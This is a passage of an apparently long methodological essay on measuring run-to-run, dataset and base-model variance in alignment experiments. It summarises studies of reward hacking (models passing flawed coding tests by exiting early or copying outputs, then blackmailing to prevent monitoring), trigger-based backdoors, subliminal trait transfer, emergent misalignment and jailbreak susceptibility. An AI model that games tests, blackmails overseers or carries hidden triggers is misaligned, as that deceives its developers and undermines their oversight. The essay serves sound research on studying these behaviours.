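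This check also shows whether using the same seed in both arms cancels the variation between runs, as using the same items cancels their difficulty. It did a quarter of the way through training, when one seed gave unsafe rates of 33.5% and 33.7% in the two arms and the other gave 28.8% and 28.7%. But halfway through, changing the seed raised the rate in the filtered arm by about 1 point and lowered it in the unfiltered arm by 1.5. By then the runs had diverged too much for the seed to affect both arms in the same way. Hoque and Hossain found the same with their finished models, where going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples changed the error rate by −1.4, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5 points with four different seeds. Using the same seed in both arms does no harm, but more runs are still needed.

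### Permutation tests with few runs

An interval based on three or five runs assumes that run scores are normally distributed, which so few runs can't confirm. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used one in a study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

Models that learn to hack rewards can become broadly misaligned. Earlier work found that this misalignment is much less likely if the prompt during training describes hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether training a model beforehand on documents with the same message would also protect it. They generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately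 incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting early or by copying the expected outputs into its program.

Each run's misalignment score is an average of ten measures. Eight come from automated audits, and the other two are how often the model tries to prevent monitoring through blackmail and how often it frames a colleague for a violation. The documents did not protect the model, since the four runs that started from the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five that started from the ordinary model scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

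The paper reports two sets of error bars for these results. Those in the main figure come from resampling individual evaluation results pooled across the runs, and the paper notes that they can understate the variation between runs. Those in an appendix come from resampling whole runs, which are the right unit. But with only four runs, this still gives an interval only a little over half as wide as the standard one, partly because resampling can't produce a run more extreme than those observed.

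The permutation test works as follows:

1. Suppose that the documents make no difference. The nine scores would then have been the same whichever runs carried the label "documents".
2. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine runs carry the label.
3. For each way, compute the difference between the average of those four runs and the average of the other five.
4. The p-value is the share of the 126 differences that are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

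The four document runs have the four highest scores, so no other labelling gives a larger difference in that direction. Labelling the four lowest-scoring runs as document runs gives a slightly smaller difference in the other direction. The actual labelling is therefore the most extreme of the 126, and the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. When the researchers left out the blackmail measure, two of the 126 labellings were at least as extreme, and p rose to 0.016.

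The p-value could not have been lower than 1/126, or about 0.008, because the observed labelling is one of the 126 and always counts towards it. When both arms have the same number of runs, at least two labellings always count, because swapping all the labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction.

| Runs per arm | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
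| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per arm, the permutation test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the intervention eliminates all bad behaviour in every run. In *DACE*, which has three runs per method, the methods' scores don't overlap on the adversarial requests, where the gap is 12.8 points, or on a test of general helpfulness, where it is 2.8 points. The test gives p = 0.10 in both cases, the lowest value it can produce. An interval based on the normal distribution distinguishes the two cases, but it assumes that three runs are enough to estimate how much a fourth would vary.

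More runs remove this limit. In the study of Greek reasoning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one difference of 6.9 points between training recipes that held across 15 separately trained models. This difference was smaller than the gap between their best and worst seeds, but the permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

In the reward-hacking study, all four document runs appear to start from the same document-trained model, so only the reinforcement learning was repeated. The p-value therefore shows only that reinforcement learning makes this particular model more misaligned than the ordinary one. If chance in the document training left that model unusually prone to misalignment, all four runs would share that tendency. A claim about training on such documents in general would require several document-trained models, each with its own reinforcement learning run, and ideally several sets of documents.

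### Results that split into two groups of runs

All the methods above compare averages, which can mislead when a behaviour either appears or doesn't. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found an example in December 2025 while studying backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to act like different US presidents in response to strings of digits. Each string was random except for a number in a fixed position, so "57201609" meant the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. They then tested the model on presidents absent from the training data.

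With some seeds, the model learned the rule and responded correctly for the new presidents, but with others it failed. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss, which measures how well the model fits its training examples, showed no matching change.

As with the maze agents described earlier, an average and a standard deviation wouldn't describe either group of runs. The useful figures are the share of runs that succeed and the typical score within each group.

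A developer who trains once on a suspicious dataset and finds no hidden behaviour can't conclude that the dataset is harmless, because another seed might produce the behaviour. Watching the training loss wouldn't reveal the behaviour either.

The sudden jump resembles grokking, in which a network that has already memorized its training examples abruptly starts to generalize. Grokking experiments usually use very small networks, so researchers can do many runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trains networks with about 12,000 parameters on arithmetic and reports each result as the share of runs that generalize, out of at least ten. Before adopting this rule, the team had three apparently clear findings from single seeds, including that training on a graphics processor suppressed grokking. All three disappeared when they ran more seeds.

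Even with ten training runs, the share that succeed is very uncertain. If five succeed, the 95% interval is 19% to 81%. Comparing shares between groups is harder still. If a behaviour appears in four of five control runs and one of five treated runs, an exact test gives p = 0.21. Only a complete split, five of five against none of five, gives a p-value as low as 0.008.

An effect can also be harder to interpret when runs fall into two groups. In the reward-hacking study, some runs that started from the ordinary model never learned to hack, and their misalignment did not increase. Jose and Stastny average these runs separately, and their main comparison covers the models that did learn. It therefore shows how misaligned a model becomes if it learns to hack. The documents also made models learn to hack faster and more reliably, which this comparison leaves out. A developer who wants to know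 the overall risk needs both the chance that a run learns to hack and the misalignment that follows.

With so few runs, plotting each one is the most informative way to present the results. Jose and Stastny do this in their appendix, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos list the score for each seed. Readers can then see whether a large standard deviation comes from general scatter or from one failed run. They still can't tell how common such failures are, because one low score in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

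### Do lucky seeds produce better models?

Jordan objects to this concern about seeds because two runs can score differently on a test set without differing in quality. One run may get a few more of those particular items right and do no better on new items.

Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

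The explanation is that the errors are nearly independent. Each image has some probability of fooling a newly trained network, and whether a network gets one image wrong says almost nothing about whether it will get another wrong. If eᵢ is that probability for image i, and there are n images, the variance between runs should be

(e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂) + … + eₙ(1 − eₙ)) / n²

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about one-twentieth of the test-set variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points in true accuracy.

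In the terms of generalizability theory, almost all the variation between these runs is an interaction between runs and items. This variation shrinks as the number of items grows, and an ordinary standard error over items already includes it. If the same were true of alignment studies, the variance between training runs, R, would be close to zero, and one run per arm with a large test set would be enough.

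A check shows whether this could explain the results above. If errors are independent across items, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average error rate. The table compares this ceiling with the observed values, in percentage points.

| Study and condition | Items | Observed standard deviation between runs | Ceiling if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
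| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, accuracy in Greek | 1,000 | 4.4 | about 1.4 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, filtered data | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, unfiltered data | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *DACE*, the MAGIC runs | 2,000 | 1.55 | 0.9 |
| *DACE*, the DACE runs | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hoque and Hossain, all training sizes | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Jordan's explanation fits the competition entry well. The item interval that wrongly excluded zero implies a standard error of about 0.5 points for the difference between two models. The new seeds imply that two runs on the same amount of data differ by about 0.4 points, so the interval was wide enough to cover the variation between seeds. The false finding looks like a chance result, which is more likely when researchers compare several training sizes. It is weak evidence of hidden differences between runs. The figures for DACE and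 MAGIC are also compatible with their ceilings, given only three runs each.

The Greek accuracy scores and the filtered image models exceed their ceilings several times over. A run that omits the requested final line on 41% of questions repeats the same mistake, so its errors are far from independent. The result for the filtered models is less certain because of the apparent copying error and because the two later runs on filtered data gave almost identical rates.

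Jordan also identifies exceptions in which runs do differ in true accuracy. One is unstable training, including the fine-tuning of BERT-large, an early language model. Another is short training. After 4 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors would have produced 0.22. The gap between seeds also shrank with training for the image generators, from almost 5 points early on to less than half a point at the end.

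The most important exception for alignment occurs when the test data differ from the training data. The CIFAR-10 test images resemble the training images, so the training examples largely determine how a network should classify them. Alignment researchers often want to know how a model behaves in situations that its training did not cover. For example, they may ask a model fine-tuned on insecure code about unrelated subjects, or give a model trained on ethical advice an opportunity for blackmail. The training examples allow many behaviors in such situations, and the seed can influence which one the model learns. In the presidents experiment, runs that fitted the training data equally well behaved completely differently on new triggers, and adding test items would not have removed the difference.

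## Generated training data: would another dataset give the same effect?

In most of the retraining experiments described so far, every run used the same examples. Fraser and colleagues, for instance, trained models with five seeds on fixed datasets. But language models write much of the training data for alignment interventions, and the same model would write different examples if researchers ran it again. Very few studies have regenerated their data and retrained, so D, the variance between dataset draws, is the least measured component of the variance in an intervention's effect.

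### Four meanings of "different data"

Two training runs can differ in their data in four ways, and each row of this table supports a wider claim than the row above it.

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | Claim that the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the examples | Every example | Training on this dataset has this effect |
| The draw of examples | The generating model, its prompts and the filters | This generating procedure has this effect |
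| The generating model or its prompts | The behaviour to teach and the general approach | The approach works with other generators and wordings |
| The whole dataset | Only the purpose | Data made for this purpose has this effect, whoever makes it |

In *SHARD*, models learned from their own revised answers. Shuffling those answers would give a new order, and having the model revise its answers again under the same guidelines would give a new draw. Rewriting the guidelines would change the generating prompt. Another team's examples of helpful answers to sensitive questions would be a new dataset with the same purpose.

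A new training seed changes only the order of the training examples and the adapter's starting weights. Suppose the researchers in the invented study train ten models per arm, all on that arm's one dataset. The variance from training runs falls from 32 to 3.2, but the 18 from dataset draws remains, because any peculiarity of the dataset affects all ten models. A standard error calculated from the spread among the models would be 1.8 points, while the correct figure for these two sources together is 4.6. If each model were trained on its own newly generated dataset, the standard error would be 2.2 with the same number of training runs.

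This calculation assumes a standard deviation of 3 points between dataset draws. There is almost no evidence on whether that is realistic.

### Another draw from the same generator

The most direct evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from the teacher model that wrote its training data, although the data have no visible connection to the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher a preference for an animal, such as wolves, and have it write sequences of random numbers. They filter out any reference to the trait and fine-tune a student on the rest. They also fine-tune a control student on sequences from a teacher without the preference, then ask both students neutral questions.

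*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) varies two seeds separately, one for generating the dataset and one for training the student. In its experiments with Qwen, the dataset seed explains most of the variance in how strongly the student acquires the trait. If that were true of alignment interventions generally, retraining on one dataset with different training seeds would miss the larger source of error.

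This may not be true in general. The trait reaches the student through faint statistical patterns in the numbers, which probably vary more from draw to draw than the content of explicit demonstrations does. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also gives a reason to expect the average effect to survive a new draw. The paper counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then built artificial datasets by sampling from those frequencies and using the untrained model's own sequences as templates. On small Pythia models, the resampled sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer, depending on the trait and the model. Much of the effect therefore depends on the teacher's overall frequencies, which a new draw would reproduce, rather than on particular sequences.

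Separating D from R requires several datasets with at least two training runs on each. Drawing different subsets from one large pool of examples takes less work and approximates this. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which isn't about alignment, repeated its fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B with three sampling seeds on 30 tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. An alignment team could generate ten times as many examples as it needs and train each model on a separate tenth. This would show how much the choice of examples matters, as long as the pool doesn't repeat the same few ideas.

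#### Repetitive data and the spread between runs

How much two generated datasets differ depends partly on how varied the generator's output is. If the generator keeps returning to a few themes, 10,000 examples may carry little more information than a few hundred independent ones, and the dominant themes vary by chance from one dataset to the next.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, found signs of this in work on memory, not alignment. They taught a model 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. To limit forgetting, they had the model generate 300 practice examples before each new set, imitating what it had learned earlier, and trained it on these alongside the new material. They measured the share of all the questions it could still answer correctly at the end.

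The researchers ran one version of this method at two generation temperatures, with three seeds each. At a temperature of 1.5, the model retained 20.8% of the answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. At 0.7, where the practice examples are less varied, the average was almost the same (21.2%), but the standard deviation was 7.9 points. The three runs at 0.7 scored 30.3%, 16.2% and 17.1%. A team that had done only the 30.3% run would have thought that the lower temperature helped a great deal.

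The researchers conclude that varied data change the spread of the results but not their average. Three runs per temperature are weak evidence for either claim. If the true spreads were equal and the scores normally distributed, the two standard deviations would differ by a factor at least this large about 13% of the time. The standard error of the difference between the averages is nearly 5 points, so varied data may also have a substantial effect on the average.

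Other results in the same paper strengthen the link between generated data and spread. The main experiment covers 48 conditions, half of which use generated practice examples. According to the published tables, the median standard deviation between runs is about 2.3 points with generated examples and 0.25 without. The gap remains among conditions that retain between 12% and 32%, where the medians are 2.7 with generated examples and 0.6 without. This narrower comparison matters because most conditions without generated examples retain very little, which leaves little room for variation.

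Each run generates its own practice examples, so these spreads combine variation between training runs with variation between data draws. The spreads also build up over 100 rounds of training, each based on a model shaped by the earlier rounds, so they don't indicate how large D would be in a study that generates its data once. But they suggest that a pipeline that regenerates its data can vary several times as much as one that doesn't.

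### When 2% of the examples change

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which small differences between datasets mattered even though thousands of examples were the same. Alignment midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Developers train the model on many documents about how it should behave, hoping to shape what it learns from later examples.

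In their main experiment, a model assigns trading ships to routes. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of such documents, taught it to follow instructions, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatch decisions. The charter and profit favoured the same choice in every decision, so the examples didn't show which motive to adopt. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the two conflict.

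| Midtraining documents | Measure | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | Maximizes profit | 92% | 46% |

The 2% is 164 examples. The same sensitivity appeared in two Gemma models and with other amounts of midtraining, so an unlucky training run probably doesn't explain it. The change was not visible in ordinary conversation. The charter-trained models knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates with or without the 164 examples.

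This result doesn't measure D, because the researchers chose all 164 replacements to point in the same direction. Another draw from their original generator would have contained no such examples, since its scenarios always made the two motives agree. The experiment shows how strongly a model can respond to a small systematic change, but it doesn't measure how often such a change happens by chance.

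Chance could produce an unusually flawed dataset only if the generator's mistakes came in groups. Suppose a generator wrongly favours profit in 2% of examples, independently each time. A dataset of 8,192 examples would then contain about 164 mistakes, and 95% of such datasets would have an error rate between 1.7% and 2.3%. All the datasets would be flawed to nearly the same degree, so regenerating the data would hardly change the result.

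Now suppose that the generator first writes 50 outlines and expands each into about 164 examples, a common way to make generated data more varied. If each outline has a 1% chance of favouring profit by accident, about 60% of datasets will contain no flawed outline and 40% will contain at least one. The average share of bad examples across datasets is only 1%, but datasets with and without a flawed outline could produce very different models. Retraining on one dataset with new seeds would not reveal this, since every run would use examples from the same outlines. Checking the outlines would be more effective than checking a random sample of examples, and would take far fewer resources than training more models.

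The sensitivity was probably so high because the other 98% of the examples were consistent with more than one motive. When every example clearly favoured the charter, even models without charter midtraining learned the demonstrated rules. A few stray examples should therefore matter more when the model has to infer a behaviour than when the rest of the data demonstrate it directly. Much alignment training aims at behaviour the model has to infer, because developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation.

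### Another generator or generating prompt

A new draw keeps the instructions and the generating model fixed, but both can affect the trained model in ways that someone reading the data would not notice. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B twice on answers to 11,000 general instructions, using the same prompts, settings and training seed. The original Qwen model wrote the answers for one run, and a copy fine-tuned to count letters in words wrote them for the other. The model trained on the copy's answers became better at counting letters, although the instructions had nothing to do with counting. Its accuracy stayed far below the copy's 97.6%.

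The paper cites a report that such hidden transfer doesn't occur when the teacher and student come from different base models. If so, the risk is greatest in methods like SHARD, where a model generates its own training data. Replacing the generator with a slightly different version of the same model could then change the result, even if the examples look equivalent.

Changing the prompt usually alters the examples more visibly. When Kutasov and colleagues told the generating model to weigh ethical considerations, misbehaviour after training fell by a further 12 points. That figure comes from the best of several wordings, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat, but it is far larger than the 3 points assumed for dataset draws in the invented study. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to rewrite web text for pretraining.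 The choice of prompt moved average benchmark scores from 11.81 to 15.31, while generators above 1 billion parameters brought little or no further gain.

Baines and colleagues compared two sets of documents that taught the same rules in different forms. Their fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. For the other two, midtraining on the first set raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance by 34 points, to 53%, and Gemma-3-27B's by 11 points, to 37%. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed models following those two rules with an equal amount of text that only described such behaviour, the gains shrank in both models. A paper that tested only the first set and concluded that training on documents about the rules works would have overstated the case.

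These changes are deliberate, and people choose prompts for a reason, so it makes little sense to treat the prompts in such studies as a random sample. But if other teams will write their own prompts, the reported uncertainty should include the differences above, and researchers can't estimate those from one generating prompt per arm.

Researchers can also use human-written data instead of generated data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) worried that subliminal learning from model-written data might contribute to emergent misalignment. They built two datasets from a chemistry question-and-answer site, pairing each question with either its highest-voted or its lowest-voted human answer. Training on the lowest-voted answers made the model broadly misaligned. So did training on the highest-voted answers, which one might have picked as a harmless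 control, though the effect was weaker. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on model-written text.

### Another dataset with the same purpose

Testing the broadest of the four claims requires comparing datasets that different people built for the same purpose. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the largest such comparison for emergent misalignment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen narrow datasets, including insecure code, false answers, flattery, and bad advice about medicine, finance, law and cars. All 104 resulting models had the same training settings. They then tested these models on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items on the subject of each model's training data.

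Each effect is a fraction of the possible increase. If a model misbehaves on 20% of items before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the effect is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average effect over the datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across the eight models.

The datasets also differed widely. Averaged over the models, training on flattery had an effect of 0.33 and training on false answers 0.31, more than twice the effect of bad financial advice. This gap is slightly inflated because the averages for flattery and false answers leave out some kinds of misbehaviour that usually change little. On the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, financial advice produced the most misaligned answers of the three, at 18%, compared with 17% for flattery and 8% for false answers. The two tests ranked 21% of all pairs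 of datasets in opposite orders. Datasets and items therefore interact, since the dataset that appears most harmful depends on the items used.

Domingues and colleagues report averages by model and by dataset but not the 104 individual effects, so one can't fully divide the variance among models, datasets and their interaction. A check in their appendix allows a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between datasets. They recomputed each model's average thirteen times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and the standard deviation of the results was between 2% and 10% of that model's average. Leaving out one of thirteen values moves an average by a twelfth of that value's distance from it, so the standard deviation between individual datasets must be twelve times as large, or roughly 24% to 120% of the model's average effect. The upper end may come from a model whose average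 is close to zero.

The published 95% intervals are much narrower than this spread suggests. They come from resampling the test items 300 times, and for Llama-3.3-70B the interval runs from 0.302 to 0.310, which implies a standard error of 0.002. If we treat the thirteen datasets as a sample of those that someone might have built, the standard error is at least about 0.02, ten times as large. The narrow interval is right for a claim about these thirteen datasets and 104 trained models. The intervals also leave out variation between training seeds, as the paper notes.

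Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of datasets, because every model trained on the same ones and a dataset that is equally harmful to all of them doesn't affect the ranking. The rankings from any two datasets had an average correlation of 0.80, but the correlation between the maths and medical datasets was only 0.33. With thirteen new datasets, the models at the top and bottom would probably keep their places, but the four in the middle, with effects between 0.197 and 0.236, might not. Domingues and colleagues treat Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220) as clearly different. If the gap between those two models varied across datasets with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the average gap would have a standard error of 0.014, and a difference of 0.016 could easily be chance.

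The researchers also trained only one model for each combination, so when a model reacts unusually to one dataset, the cause could be a real interaction or an unusual run. They trained matching control models on good answers, using the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore can't explain a difference between the two. However, two runs that start from the same seed can still diverge, as the retrained image generators showed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall result because the controls were consistent. Their effects averaged −0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.063, while those of the models trained on bad answers averaged 0.233.

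The exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which had an effect of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. An estimate of what insecure code does to Ministral would also depend heavily on which harmless code the researchers compared it with.

Capability training shows similar differences between datasets. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, and scores on all three benchmarks differed substantially depending on the dataset. These differences reflect everything that varies between teams' data, including subject, style, difficulty and generator. They can't replace the missing measurements of D, because two draws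 from one generator should resemble each other far more than two teams' datasets do.

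## The base model: pretraining run, family and size

When teams fine-tune the same released base model, their models all inherit the effects of its pretraining, including those due to chance. A claim that an intervention improves models in general has to account for differences between pretraining runs, model families and model sizes.

Hardly any intervention study repeats pretraining, because it takes too much compute. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for the post-training that turned it into an assistant. They cite about 15,000 GPU-hours, on an older type of GPU, for pretraining one 7-billion-parameter model.

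### Another pretraining run on the same data

Chang and colleagues avoided most of this cost by using DataDecide, a public collection of 1-billion-parameter base models. It includes three pretraining runs with different seeds for each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text). The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. This is a G study with post-training seeds nested within pretraining runs and pretraining runs nested within recipes.

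Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For every model and prompt, a judge determined the share of answers that were not refusals. The researchers then correlated these shares across prompts for each pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
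|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run, but not post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models from one pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts. Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data share much less of their failures, and changing the data as well reduces the overlap only a little further. The overlap ranked in this order in all 25 recipes.

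The judge counted about 53% of answers as non-refusals, but the figure was 28% after a correction based on human labels. If the judge made the same mistakes on two nearly identical models, it could inflate their agreement, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 in the uncorrected correlation (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

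Fixing the seed doesn't reproduce a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues repeated one base model's pretraining twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences made such runs diverge from the first step. After post-training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same recipe than to the 0.985 for models sharing a pretraining run.

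### How often a model fails and on which prompts

Chang and colleagues also divided up the variance in each model's overall non-refusal rate, and the result looks quite different. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

Variation in which prompts a model fails on can be divided similarly, using the correlations. Models that share neither recipe nor run still correlate at 0.779, because some prompts work better than others on every model. If the rates vary across prompts by about the same amount in every model, the remaining 0.221 consists of 0.032 for the recipe, 0.173 for the pretraining run and 0.016 for the post-training seed.

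| Source of differences between models | Share for which prompts | Share for how often | 95% interval for how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The two columns can differ because a correlation ignores a model's overall failure rate. Two models that each fail on 500 of 1,000 prompts have the same failure rate even if they fail on entirely different prompts. A pretraining run mostly changes which prompts succeed, and those changes largely cancel in an average over thousands of prompts. A recipe is more likely to shift the whole average. The run clearly matters more than the recipe for individual prompts, but the intervals in the last column are too wide to establish that the recipe matters more for the overall rate.

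The largest source of variance therefore depends on the question. A list of a model's weaknesses, used for example to write new training examples against them, is partly specific to one pretraining run. A prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten did the same to a model with a new post-training seed 75% of the time, and to a model from a new pretraining run 61% of the time. The most effective of 91 jailbreak families was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a new post-training seed and 27% of pairs with a new pretraining run.

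Even for the overall rate, one model per recipe is unreliable. Comparing two recipes using one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. A one-model estimate of a recipe's average has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between recipes. The published variance shares imply that the pretraining run alone contributes a standard error of about 2.7 points and the post-training seed alone about 2.1. Adding post-training runs on the same base model would not reduce the 2.7 points, whereas using three base models with one post-training run each would reduce the total standard error to 1.99.

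These results come from small models. The gap between the correlations for a shared run and for a new run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, with no clear trend. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give a reason to expect a smaller gap in larger models. They compared the probabilities that models from different pretraining seeds assign to the next word, and found that the larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. But models that agree about ordinary text may still disagree about jailbreaks, which are deliberately unlike most of the text they were trained on.

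### Does the intervention's effect depend on the pretraining run?

In most intervention studies, both arms start from the same base model, so the model's general tendency to refuse cancels out when the arms are compared. The interaction between the base model and the intervention does not cancel, and it counts as error if the claim extends to other base models. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety training and had no control arm, so their variance components describe variation in the level of refusals and don't measure variation in an intervention's effect.

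Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that the interaction can be substantial even between models that look alike. They split a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters into six branches and trained each on a final 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. After identical instruction training, all six scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

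The researchers next trained every branch on the same examples of preferred and less preferred answers, a common way to make a model more helpful. As a side effect, this weakened refusals of harmful requests. The branch that finished on web text lost 32.2 percentage points, and the branch that finished on safety text lost 24.0. The 8.2-point difference has a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds, so treating each seed as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 6.0 to 10.4. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap of 10.8 points, although both branches learned the arithmetic equally well.

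The three seeds cover only the later training stages, not the final stretch of pretraining, so they alone can't rule out that the safety branch was a lucky run. Other experiments in the paper make luck an unlikely explanation. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on both filtered web text and safety text, it lost about 21 points of refusal if the safety text came last and about 36 if it came first. The difference went in the same direction in another model, Pythia-1B, which lost 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text.

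The gap is limited evidence of greater safety, because the safety branch also refused more harmless requests and a classifier of harmful output found at most a weak difference between the branches. The gap also shrank as the 500 million tokens made up less of total pretraining, from 9.1 points at 1% to 3.0 at 0.1% and 0.5 at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the exact course of the decline is uncertain.

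Because the researchers deliberately chose different final texts, their result doesn't estimate how much an effect would vary between pretraining runs that differ only by chance. It does show that models with matching scores before an intervention can respond to it differently. Similar scores on the usual benchmarks therefore can't alone establish that a result will transfer to another base model.

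The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a study outside alignment, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026). It tested a short preliminary training stage on artificial bracket languages, meant to help a model learn real languages from less text, and repeated each setup three times. In models with 154 million parameters, the same setup sometimes reduced the amount of text needed in one run and increased it in another. Runs can probably diverge more after an intervention at the very start of training than after fine-tuning, so the size of this instability may not carry over.

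### Base models from different families

A model family is a series of models from one developer, usually with similar architecture and training data. Switching to another family changes the pretraining run, data, architecture and much of the post-training at once.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's cognitive biases depend more on its base model or its fine-tuning data. One such bias is preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. In a crossed design, they fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Results from two other base models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, supported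 this finding. The researchers attribute the patterns to pretraining, but the crossed comparison included only two base models, so it can't show whether the cause was the pretraining text, the architecture or the size.

The comparison of emergent misalignment by Domingues and colleagues is more informative about the effect of an intervention. Treating the eight base models as a sample gives an average effect of 0.23, as a fraction of the possible increase in misbehaviour, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.37. The interval for a single new model is wider, because one model can lie far from the average. If the effects are normally distributed, it runs from about −0.19 to 0.65. The study therefore supports the claim that this kind of fine-tuning data tends to cause misalignment, but it is of little use for predicting the effect on a particular new model.

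Part of this spread may come from the fine-tuning method. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because of its unusual architecture. Their adapter was set up to modify the full attention mechanism, which only 16 of the model's 64 layers have, and it left the corresponding part of the other 48 unchanged. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest effect, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. An adapter configuration that is standard for one model family can therefore be a weaker or harsher intervention in another.

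Model families also respond differently to training meant to improve alignment. For instance, the midtraining documents from Baines and colleagues helped GLM-4.5-Air about three times as much as Gemma-3-27B.

### Why size is not a random facet

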